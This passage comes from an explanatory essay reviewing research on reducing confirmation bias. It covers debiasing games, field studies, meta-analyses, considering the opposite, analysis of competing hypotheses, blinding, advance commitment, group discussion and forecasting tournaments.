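Chess players meet both conditions, and so do weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. Political forecasters meet neither, because the events they predict depend on too many accidents and they get little useful feedback. The fingerprint examiners may work with regular patterns, but in real cases they seldom learn who left a print. Emergency doctors may never hear about a clot that another hospital found a week later. One person can have good intuitions about one part of a job and poor ones about another. An experienced doctor may be right to trust her sense that a patient is seriously ill, but not her sense of how he will be in five years.

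A nutrition researcher gets no prompt feedback on her judgments about eggs, because heart disease takes decades to develop and nobody can trace it to a particular meal. Her gut feeling about eggs therefore deserves little more trust than an egg eater's, and we have no good reason to think she is less attached to her opinions. Her advantage is that she knows which studies exist, how they can go wrong and what a typical result looks like. She also works among people who want to find her mistakes. The 17 DNA examiners and the 73 research teams exposed errors and disagreements that no single expert could have noticed by thinking harder. An expert whose work nobody checks in this way loses much of that advantage.

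## Does teaching people about bias reduce it?

In classroom trials, teaching people about bias reduces it a little on average. Researchers have rarely checked whether the gain lasts beyond a few months or affects decisions that people don't know are tests. Psychologists once expected a smaller gain because the first attempts went badly.

### Early attempts

Fischhoff's *Debiasing* (1982) distinguished four ways to train people out of a bias. A teacher can warn them that it exists, tell them which way it will push their judgement, give them feedback on their own answers, or put them through a longer programme of feedback and coaching. For example, a teacher could warn the egg eater that people read studies unfairly, or tell her that she will be too hard on studies that find harm. Feedback would show her how she had rated each study, and coaching would repeat this many times with advice on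 how to do better.

Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009), in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?*, reported that warnings about bias, descriptions of it and a single round of feedback had done very little to reduce it, and that even intensive personal coaching had produced only moderate gains. They thought 25 years of further research had not changed this conclusion.

But Fischhoff's chapter mainly reviewed attempts to reduce overconfidence and hindsight bias (the feeling after an event that one would have predicted it), so it was weak evidence about whether training can reduce confirmation bias.

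The overconfidence experiments show two problems that later trainers had to solve. Warnings had little effect, and training carried over only partly to other tasks. In the eight experiments of *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978), people were almost always overconfident, even after hearing that the tasks were hard. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback every time. They improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over modestly to several similar tasks and not at all to two others.

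Training may fail to transfer because people don't notice that a new problem has the same structure as an old one. Weather forecasters, for example, are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Longer education seems to transfer better, since courses in statistics and graduate training in psychology or medicine make people more likely to use statistics in everyday reasoning.

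Daniel Kahneman remained doubtful about training people to avoid bias. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* quotes him as saying in 2018 that it can at best teach people to reason when prompted, and that the world doesn't provide those prompts. He said that for most people, "in the heat of argument, the rules go out the window."

### A detective game

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a computer game that combines all four of Fischhoff's strategies. An American intelligence research agency paid for the work to reduce errors by its analysts. The player is an amateur detective who is looking for a missing neighbour and has to make decisions on limited evidence, many of them designed to elicit bias. At the end of each of the three levels, experts explain three biases, and the game shows the player how biased her choices were. She then does practice problems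 and finds out straight away whether she got them right.

The three biases are confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining someone's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better. In one of the problems on confirmation bias, a baker makes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. The cake turns out well, and the baker thinks the honey is the reason. The game teaches players to test this by leaving out the honey and keeping the margarine and brown flour, because if the cake is just as good, the honey wasn't the reason. Many people would instead bake another cake with honey.

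Morewedge and colleagues recruited people in Pittsburgh and randomly assigned them to play the game, which took about an hour, or watch a half-hour video. The video defined the same biases, acted out examples and suggested remedies, but gave no practice or feedback. Participants took a bias test before the training, immediately after it and again online eight weeks later. The first two tests had 243 participants and the third had 196. The table shows how far bias fell from the first test, as an effect size (*d*).

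| | Game, straight after | Game, 8 weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The game beat the video on every measure, but its effect on confirmation bias shrank by almost half in two months. In a second experiment, with a different game and three other biases, including anchoring, the game's advantage was much smaller. Overall bias fell by 1.74 after the game and 1.75 after the video, and 12 weeks later the reductions were 1.16 and 1.07. The game still had a slight edge after adjusting for people's starting scores.

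These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of the training, because neither experiment had an untrained group and everyone had practised on the first test before taking the second. In an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues that used five such games, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who played the games. The *d*s are also hard to compare with those from studies that compare separate groups, because the paper seems to divide the average improvement by how much improvements varied from person to person. The comparison between the game and the training video is sounder, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. But the game took twice as long, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time.

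Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the three biases and tell them apart. Both groups began with about 35 points out of 100. Scores rose to 69 after the video and 59 after the game, although the game had reduced bias more. Two months later the two groups knew about the same amount. Being able to define confirmation bias is therefore a poor sign that someone has learned to avoid it.

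The game's effect also carried over to new kinds of problem. The test had six types of question on confirmation bias, and the game taught only three. Right after the game, people had improved about as much on the untaught types (*d* = 0.79) as on the taught ones (*d* = 0.78). Eight weeks later, the improvement was larger on the untaught types (*d* = 0.65) than on the taught ones (*d* = 0.24). This odd result suggests that something other than the lessons, such as practice with the test, was partly responsible. It is also not entirely clear which types the game taught. The 2015 paper seems to list Wason's four-card puzzle as untaught, while a later paper on the same game describes it as one of the three taught types.

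### A test that nobody announced

Everyone who played the game in Pittsburgh knew they were taking a test of bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to answer Kahneman's objection by hiding the test. HEC Paris, a business school, offered the same game to students in three graduate programmes as free training in managerial decisions, and nearly all of them signed up for one of the sessions, which ran over 20 days. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes, by which time some had played the game and others had not. The course outline didn't mention the case, different staff taught it, and nobody connected it with the game.

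In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and has to decide whether to start a race or pull out. Racing could pay well, but the engine might fail, and pulling out would certainly cost a lot. One graph shows the temperature at each past race in which an engine failed, and has no clear pattern on its own. A second graph, drawn on a different scale, shows the races without a failure. Comparing the two shows that an engine is almost certain to fail on a day as cold as the day of the race. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launching in cold weather in 1986.

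Sellier and colleagues excluded students who might have known the case, which left 290 answers. Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained students. That is a reduction of about 13 percentage points, but the true reduction could be as small as 2 points or as large as 26.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* first reported in its abstract that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the wrong option. The abstract now gives 19%, which is the 13.4-point drop divided by the 72.2% of untrained students who chose it. Readers can easily mistake this for 19 fewer wrong choices per 100 students, when the drop was about 13.

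The study's main weakness is that students chose their own training dates. Those who trained early may have been keener or more careful than those who put it off, and 22 of the 108 untrained students had signed up for a session but never attended. Trained students averaged 2.44 out of 3 on the cognitive reflection test, compared with 2.18 for untrained students. The game might have made the trained students more reflective, or more reflective students might have signed up sooner.

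Sellier and colleagues replied that the effect hardly changed when they adjusted for reflection scores, grades and several other differences, and that reflection scores didn't predict who chose to race. They also compared only students who trained shortly before the case with those who trained shortly after it, since people who chose neighbouring dates should be much alike. Among the 94 who trained within three days of the case, 48.0% of those who trained before it chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who trained after it. Within one day, the figures were 50.0% and 85.7%, but only 14 students in that comparison had not yet trained.

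These checks make it unlikely that keen students account for the whole result. A randomised trial would be more convincing, and so would preregistration, which the study didn't have.

The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Of the students who had played 11 days or less before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had played 43 to 52 days before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups, but with so few students they couldn't have detected a moderate one. The sessions ran for only 20 days, so almost everyone in the classes with late cases had already played. The 57 students were therefore probably in different classes from most of the untrained students, which makes comparing the two groups less reliable.

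It is also unclear what the students learned. They had to justify their decisions in writing, and two raters who didn't know which students had been trained counted the arguments on each side. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but hardly any more against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). They paid no more attention to temperature, which should have decided the question. So the training seems to have made them less keen on racing without making them look harder at the evidence against it. The students wrote their justifications after deciding, so these may not be their actual reasons.

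Someone who has learned to distrust her first idea will do better when it is wrong and worse when it is right, and Sellier and colleagues tested only a case where it was wrong. They checked whether training had just made students more timid. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but this didn't explain their choices. A second case, in which the team should race, would be a better check.

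### Training the experts

Heerma van Voss and colleagues tried a shorter course on professional risk analysts. Every five years, the government of an unnamed European country asks a group of these analysts to estimate the dangers of floods, pandemics, wars and other threats. The researchers tested them at the conference that ended one of these rounds, along with a comparison group of master's students in risk-related subjects. The 56 analysts who gave complete answers were about half of all such analysts in the country.

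Both groups took a test of confirmation bias, attended a 15-minute lecture on bias, and worked together on the same racing case that Sellier and colleagues had used as a hidden exam. The training took about 40 minutes. Both groups then took a second test with different questions, some of them about national risks such as terrorism.

The analysts were less biased than the students from the start on both types of question, although Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected them to do better only in their own field. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, English and previous knowledge of bias. This doesn't show that experience made the analysts better, because governments may choose people who already reason well.

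The analysts and the students improved by a similar amount, roughly a third of a standard deviation going by the reported statistics. After the training, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions, and the students to more than 45%.

We don't know how much of the improvement came from the training, because nobody took both tests without it. Half of each group took the two sets of questions in the opposite order, which controls for one set being easier but not for the effect of practice. The second test also came straight after a lecture and a case about confirmation bias, so the participants almost certainly guessed what it was meant to measure. This is good evidence that experts are willing and able to follow advice about bias on the day they hear it, but little evidence of what they did at work the next month.

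The questions, which resembled Wason's card puzzle and the cake problem, also count positive tests as bias, although Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are often sound outside a puzzle. A better score may mean only that someone has learned when logicians want a negative test. Neither type of question requires people to judge evidence on something they care about, so a person could score perfectly and still be much harder on studies she dislikes.

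### How large the average effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of such training among students, with 10,941 participants in total. On average across the 41 trials in the main analysis, trained students committed fewer biases than untrained ones (*g* = 0.26, 95% CI 0.14 to 0.39).

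A *g* of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen trained student will be less biased than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time. The ends of the interval correspond to 54% and 61%. If half of untrained students gave a biased answer to a question, about 40% would do so after average training.

The result from HEC Paris is similar in size. By the usual conversion, the fall from 72.2% to 58.8% is a *d* of about 0.33. Sellier and colleagues' study wasn't a randomised trial, so it is separate evidence pointing the same way. Both results are far below the effects of around 1 that people showed straight after playing the game in Pittsburgh, probably in large part because the Pittsburgh study had no untrained group for comparison.

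Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias. Here, "risk of bias" refers to the quality of the experiment, such as whether researchers assigned people to groups properly and reported all their results. The reviewers also found some sign that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most of the trials tested students on the kind of task they had just studied, and the review doesn't show whether anyone made better decisions outside the classroom.

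The average also hides differences between biases, and confirmation bias seems to be one of the harder ones to reduce. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post by two of the review's authors, reports that it proved almost impossible to change through education. Students could understand the bias well and still look for information that agreed with them, but training with good feedback worked well against overconfidence.

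This conflicts with the results of the game, which reduced confirmation bias in Pittsburgh and apparently in Paris. The game may be better than most courses, or its success may have depended on the test. The review's abstract describes the representativeness heuristic (judging how probable something is by how typical it looks) as hard to overcome, but that bias fell the most in the second Pittsburgh experiment. Differences in how researchers measure the bias probably explain part of this discrepancy.

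### Does it last, and does it carry over?

Training is of little use to someone researching her own questions unless it lasts and transfers to new problems. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or tested them without their knowledge on a realistic problem unlike those in the course. Only 12 of 52 articles qualified. All 12 measured retention, over 12 weeks at most, and 11 tested games or videos about much the same few biases. Only the study by Sellier and colleagues measured transfer.

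Most of the 12 studies still found some benefit at the later test. Korteling and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there isn't enough evidence that training will substantially help people in real life. They misread the Paris result as transfer in about 19% of the students, which they consider marginal. The training changed the choices of only about 13% of the students, which strengthens their general point.

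They also suspect that the students had learned a "trick" of looking for disconfirming evidence whenever they see a hypothesis to test, while their general tendency to favour their own beliefs stayed the same. They think many biases come from how the brain works and evolved, so a course can't remove them.

They may be right about the brain, but a trick can still be worth learning. Some of the students in Paris used what they had learned from the game on a problem about racing cars, in an unrelated class and without any reminder. Kahneman had thought people wouldn't do this. A better reason for caution is that the students had no stake in the race, whereas someone who loves eggs has a reason not to use the trick when she reads that eggs are harmful.

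There is now evidence of longer-lasting benefits. Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, tried to teach Spanish teenagers to resist causal illusions, in which people see cause and effect between unrelated things. An instructor handed out metal rings and said that a new material in them improved mental and physical performance. The pupils did puzzles while wearing the rings, and watched volunteers do exercises first without a ring and then with one. Volunteers often do better the second time because they have warmed up. The instructor then revealed that the rings did nothing, explained how the demonstration had misled the class, and taught them how to run a fair comparison.

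Afterwards the pupils played doctors testing a drug, deciding which patients should get it and seeing who recovered. Most patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so a pupil who credited the drug had fallen for the illusion. The study included 1,668 pupils in 40 schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to receive either the lesson or an astronomy workshop before the test. The lesson had a medium-to-large effect, and the researchers still found an effect six months later among 353 pupils.

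This trial avoids several weaknesses of the others because it had a proper comparison group, a large sample and a long delay. It doesn't show far transfer, because the drug test was a lot like the examples in the lesson, one of which was a cold remedy. But the skill is useful to anyone who looks up health questions. Someone who stops eating eggs and feels better needs to ask how often people feel better anyway. In an earlier, smaller trial, the same lesson changed how pupils collected evidence as well as how they judged it. Trained pupils gave the drug to fewer patients, and so saw more of what happened without it.

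### What the better courses have in common

Courses that have people practise and give them immediate feedback show the clearest advantage. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a press release about the review by Swaryandini and colleagues, says that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what bias is. Korteling and colleagues found that games generally beat videos, and that in some of the experiments they reviewed, the videos did not reduce confirmation bias at all. But feedback alone doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage. In one pair of experiments by Rhodes and colleagues, most of the games still outperformed a video on the same biases after eight weeks, but none did after 12 weeks.

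Repetition also seems to help. The review by Korteling and colleagues included four studies that let people play a game twice, and three of them found some benefit from the second play, though not for every bias. In another study, a slideshow or a game alone lost much of its effect within four weeks, but the two together did not.

Varied training probably helps people apply what they learn in new settings. Swaryandini and colleagues found that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one at a time. Sellier and colleagues suspect that their game worked in a new setting because it gives players a general rule and then has them apply it to quite different problems. Aczel and colleagues found some support for this in a study of 154 people, which compared teaching the definitions of biases with teaching people to spot the same mistake in different situations. Four weeks later,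 only the second method had improved people's judgement, and only on a group of statistical errors such as trusting small samples too much.

Some courses begin by leading people into a biased mistake, as with the metal rings, on the theory that people who think only others are biased won't pay attention to the training. Martínez and colleagues note that adults have sometimes learned as much without this step, so it may matter mainly for keeping teenagers interested.

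Most of these comparisons are between courses that differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature made the difference. Still, the importance of feedback fits the pattern across biases. Overconfidence is easy to score with quiz questions. The egg eater's reading about eggs can't be scored that way, because there is no answer key for how much weight each study deserved. A course has to teach confirmation bias with puzzles that have an answer, which are very different from her question.

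## Do fixed procedures and discussion work better than training?

Training has to change how people think, and the change has to last until they need it. A fixed procedure could help people who remain just as biased, provided they follow it, because it changes only how they do the work. For example, it might have them rate a study's methods before they see its result. Some simple procedures have done well in experiments, but the most elaborate procedure, which intelligence agencies teach their analysts, has mostly failed.

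### Considering the opposite

Two of the psychologists who ran the death penalty experiment later tested ways to prevent the bias they had found. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 people in total. In the first, volunteers again read one study that supported deterrence and one that didn't. Some received no advice. The researchers asked others to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told the rest to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite result.

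Asking people to be fair made no noticeable difference. They still favoured the study that agreed with them and still reported moving further towards their own side. People who imagined the opposite result mostly did neither. The other experiment concerned judgements of personality, as in Snyder and Swann's interviews. Materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind again worked better than urging people to be fair.

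Asking people to be fair probably fails because they think they already are. Asking whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite result gives them something specific to check. But someone who answers no isn't necessarily biased, since it can be reasonable to trust a study less when its result is surprising. The question works better on details that don't depend on the result, such as whether the study had enough participants.

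The method has worked against other errors too. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer suggested a price for a used car to experts, then asked them to value it. The suggestion had less influence on experts who first listed reasons why it might be wrong. In a 2009 study by Barbara O'Brien, volunteers who named a suspect early while reading a police file became biased towards that suspect. Asking them why they might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to name other suspects did not.

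Considering too many alternatives can also backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker tested whether listing ways a historical event could have turned out differently would reduce hindsight bias. Volunteers who had to list ten showed more bias than those who had to list two, apparently because they took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable. Two or three good reasons are probably enough.

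The least encouraging tests come from psychological research on expert witnesses. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes experiments by Sauerland and colleagues in which volunteers assessed a witness's statement after receiving a letter from either the defence or the prosecution. Volunteers leaned towards the side that had hired them. Asking them to consider the evidence for and against the witness didn't help, and neither did giving them three alternative accounts of what had happened. Arbiyah and colleagues presented an alternative account before people read the case, and found no effect in either of two experiments and only a very small one after pooling the data. Telling people that alternatives exist seems to help less than making them work out how they would have reacted to one.

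Someone working alone can easily consider the opposite. Doing so before reading anything also helps, since Leung and Urminsky halved the effect of a one-sided search by asking a similar question beforehand.

### A table of competing explanations

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a way to compare several explanations at once. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it for intelligence analysts. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "surprisingly effective", and both the American and British governments have included it in their handbooks for analysts. It has eight steps:

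1. List every plausible hypothesis, but no more than about seven.
2. List the evidence, including anything one would expect to find but hasn't.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Work along the rows, marking whether the evidence fits each hypothesis.
4. Delete any evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well.
5. Judge each hypothesis by how much evidence there is against it, not by how much there is for it.
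6. Check whether the conclusion would survive if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. List future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

Suppose the egg eater reads that people who eat eggs daily have more heart disease, and thinks of three explanations. The table below uses invented evidence. A plus means the evidence fits the explanation, a minus means it doesn't, and a zero means it has no bearing. The percentages, which are not part of ACH, are her estimates of how probable each finding would be if the explanation were true.

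| | Eggs harm everyone | Eggs are harmless, but egg eaters have other bad habits | Eggs harm only people with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her confidence at the start | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Egg eaters have more heart disease | + (90%) | + (90%) | + (90%) |
| Egg eaters smoke more than other people | 0 (50%) | + (80%) | 0 (50%) |
| Egg eaters who have never smoked also have more heart disease | + (80%) | − (30%) | + (80%) |
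| A small study finds no extra risk in people without diabetes | − (30%) | − (30%) | + (90%) |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Her confidence by Bayes' rule | 22% | 46% | 33% |

She can delete the first finding because it fits all three explanations equally well. This is useful, since that finding worried her. She then counts the minuses and concludes that eggs harm only people with diabetes. But if she multiplies her starting confidence by the percentages in each column, the harmless explanation is still the most probable, although it has the most minuses. Counting minuses ignores how plausible each explanation was at the start, as well as the evidence about smoking, which favours the harmless explanation. It also counts one small study as heavily as any other evidence against an explanation.

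Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned half to a half-day course in the method, then asked all 50 to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, he most probably came from the Conda tribe (46%), although the Dengo tribe was larger.

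Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH correctly chose the Conda, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. One in four would have got it right by guessing. ACH has no step for starting probabilities, and only three of the analysts who used it took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of those who didn't use it. ACH users were also less consistent. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

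Parts of the method changed how analysts worked. Twenty of the ACH users considered how well each piece of evidence distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained analysts. Fifteen checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst. But only five followed Heuer's central rule of judging hypotheses by the evidence against them. Most analysts in both groups weighed the evidence on both sides, which is a better method than the one the course taught. Only four of the untrained analysts counted just the supporting evidence, so there wasn't much bias for ACH to remove.

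*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that these analysts gave. The ACH users were slightly less accurate than the others. The error fell by 61% when the researchers afterwards adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, for example so that they added up to 100%, and then combined the figures from several analysts. Someone working alone can do the first step, but the second requires other people's estimates.

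Martha Whitesmith's 2019 trial tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its intelligence analysts. Volunteers judged a scenario adapted from real intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. ACH had no significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias or how many gave too much weight to evidence because of when they read it. But the trial was small and had only a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

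Other experiments had similar results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that ACH reduced bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either a lesson in ACH or general information about bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the ACH table. Otzipka and Volbert ran a preregistered trial with 159 people who knew how to assess witnesses. Those working for the defence picked out more evidence against the witness than those working for the alleged victim, and using ACH made no significant difference.

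None of these trials was large enough to rule out a small benefit, but a method that takes half a day to learn should produce a larger one. Someone working alone would do better to keep the useful parts, listing rival explanations and discarding evidence that fits them all, and then weigh the remaining evidence for and against each explanation.

### Hiding information, or delaying it

Blinding keeps information from people whose judgment it could sway. In medical trials, for example, the people who judge whether patients have recovered often don't know who received the treatment. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessors. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of the treatment by 36% on average, measured as an odds ratio. This is some of the best evidence for any procedure against bias, because it comes from real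 trials that allow a direct comparison.

Blinding is often impractical because someone assessing a case may eventually need the whole file. Forensic scientists have therefore proposed a fixed order, in which the examiner sees the most relevant information first and writes down a judgement before seeing anything that might bias it. A fingerprint examiner, for example, would describe the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's.

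*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) compared the two methods in a preregistered experiment with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals. Participants used a short checklist to estimate how likely an imaginary rapist was to reoffend, and the checklist put his risk below average. They then said whether their own estimate would be the same, higher or lower.

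Some participants saw only the facts that the checklist required, such as the man's age and previous convictions, and 48% of them departed from its result. Others also read, before using the checklist, details that made him sound dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for his victim. In this group 76% departed from the result, nearly always by judging him more dangerous. The rest read the same details only after they had used the checklist and learned the result, and 72% of them departed from it. Participants departed from the checklist clearly less often when they never saw the details, but delaying the details made little difference.

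The test has limits. Departing from the checklist isn't always a mistake, although the researchers cite earlier studies in which experts who overruled such checklists made worse predictions. Participants also recorded only their checklist answers before reading the details, not their own estimates. A fixed order might work better for people who have to record their own judgement and then justify any change. Even so, the experiment suggests that seeing information in the right order isn't enough if people are free to change their minds at the end.

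Someone working alone can, with some effort, judge a study before learning its result. She can skip the title and abstract and read the methods first, or ask a friend or a chatbot to describe how the researchers did the study without saying what they found. She then has to write down her rating of the study and keep to it after she learns the result. Celniker's experiments suggest that this would help, since supporters and opponents of the death penalty gave a study similar ratings when they didn't know its result.

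### Deciding in advance what would change one's mind

Before reading, the egg eater could also write down how much each possible result should count. This would stop her from setting the likelihood ratio to suit her prior once she knows the result, but only if she keeps to what she wrote.

Nobody seems to have tested this on people doing their own research, but there is evidence from similar cases. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked volunteers to choose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. The volunteers tended to decide that whichever qualifications the man had were the important ones. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning each candidate's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

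Registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study before anyone knows its result, are a stricter form of advance commitment. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found support for 44% of the first hypotheses tested in 71 psychology registered reports, compared with 96% in 152 ordinary articles. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

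In both cases someone else enforced the commitment. Nobody did this for Tetlock's political experts, and many of them changed their beliefs less than they had said they would. People may also write down signs that don't test their view. In the trial by Dhami and colleagues, 18 of the ACH users listed a total of 68 future signs to watch for. Only 19 of these would have counted against the analyst's conclusion, while 22 would have supported it and 27 could have gone either way. The egg eater should therefore write down a specific result that would lower her confidence and show the note to somebody who will remind her of it.

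### Reasoning as argument

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, set out in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), holds that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and decide whether to be persuaded by them, and not mainly to help individuals find the truth. Someone trying to persuade has little use for arguments against her own position, so we should expect myside bias when people produce arguments. But listeners have to avoid being misled, so they should be good at judging arguments. If both claims are right, people reason badly alone and much better when they disagree and talk it through, because each looks for the flaws that the other has missed.

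In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier, tested whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Volunteers solved logic problems and gave reasons for their answers. The researchers then presented one of each volunteer's own answers, with its reasons, as someone else's. More than half of the volunteers who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, so they weren't just rejecting whatever they were shown.

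The theory has weaknesses. Nobody can directly observe why reasoning evolved, and the finding that people are lazier about their own arguments doesn't depend on any evolutionary explanation. The experiments on biased assimilation also show that people can judge others' arguments quite unfairly when they dislike the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber can reply that people still move towards good evidence, as Guess and Coppock found, but the theory works best for problems like the volunteers' logic puzzles, where people have no stake in the answer.

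### Groups and the four cards

The most striking evidence for group discussion comes from Wason's four-card puzzle. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the original version to 143 American undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% chose the right two cards. The others discussed it in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups got it right.

Discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group of five or six has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Groups that simply copied their cleverest member would therefore have succeeded about 40% of the time, and the actual groups did much better. The 9% represents only three people, so the calculation is rough, but the gap is large.

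Later experiments have confirmed the result. Boris Maciejovsky and colleagues reported in 2013 that teams did better than individuals on this and similar puzzles, and that people who had worked in a team later did better on their own. Mercier and colleagues found the same benefit in Japan, where they had thought people might be more reluctant to argue.

The puzzle has a correct answer that one person can demonstrate to another. When a question has no such answer, the group may instead follow its most confident or popular member. Estimation questions fall between these two kinds. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then after discussion in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individuals' answers.

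Someone working alone can get part of the benefit. In a 2009 study, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to guess the dates of historical events, then to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy about half as much as averaging the first guess with another person's.

### When discussion makes people more extreme

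People who already agree often become more extreme when they talk to each other, which psychologists call group polarization. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative. People discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own side. Afterwards most of the liberal groups had become more liberal and most of the conservative groups more conservative, even in their private answers. Members of the same group also differed less from one another.

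Members of a like-minded group mostly argue for their own side, so each hears some new arguments for it and few against it. People may also shift their views to be well regarded by the rest of the group. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found evidence for both explanations, with stronger effects from the arguments.

Some of the shift can be reasonable. Suppose six people each have one independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if eggs are harmless as if they are not. Starting from even odds, each should be 75% sure that eggs are harmless. If they pool their evidence, the odds become 3^6, or 729 to 1, so all six should be nearly certain. But if all six read the same article, they have only one piece of evidence and should still be 75% sure.

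Mixed groups usually do better. Dhami and colleagues describe a small experiment by Convertino and colleagues in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All the groups showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues invited more than 500 American voters to a weekend of discussion with mixed groups, moderators and balanced briefing papers. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that divided the parties most.

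The disagreement also needs to be real. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found in 2002 that groups whose members truly disagreed looked for information in a more balanced way, and that appointing someone to play devil's advocate helped less. So the egg eater would learn more from a friend who thinks eggs are harmful than from either a forum of egg enthusiasts or a friend who agrees with her but offers to argue the other side.

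### Forecasting tournaments

Only a few experiments have directly compared training with teamwork. The largest was a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a country leaving the eurozone by a certain date. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, and randomly assigned its forecasters to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

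The organisers scored each forecast with the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Always saying 50% produces a score of 0.25. Lower scores are better. (The project used a version that doubles these numbers, which makes no difference to comparisons.)

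The training took about an hour and taught people, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average different estimates. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals.

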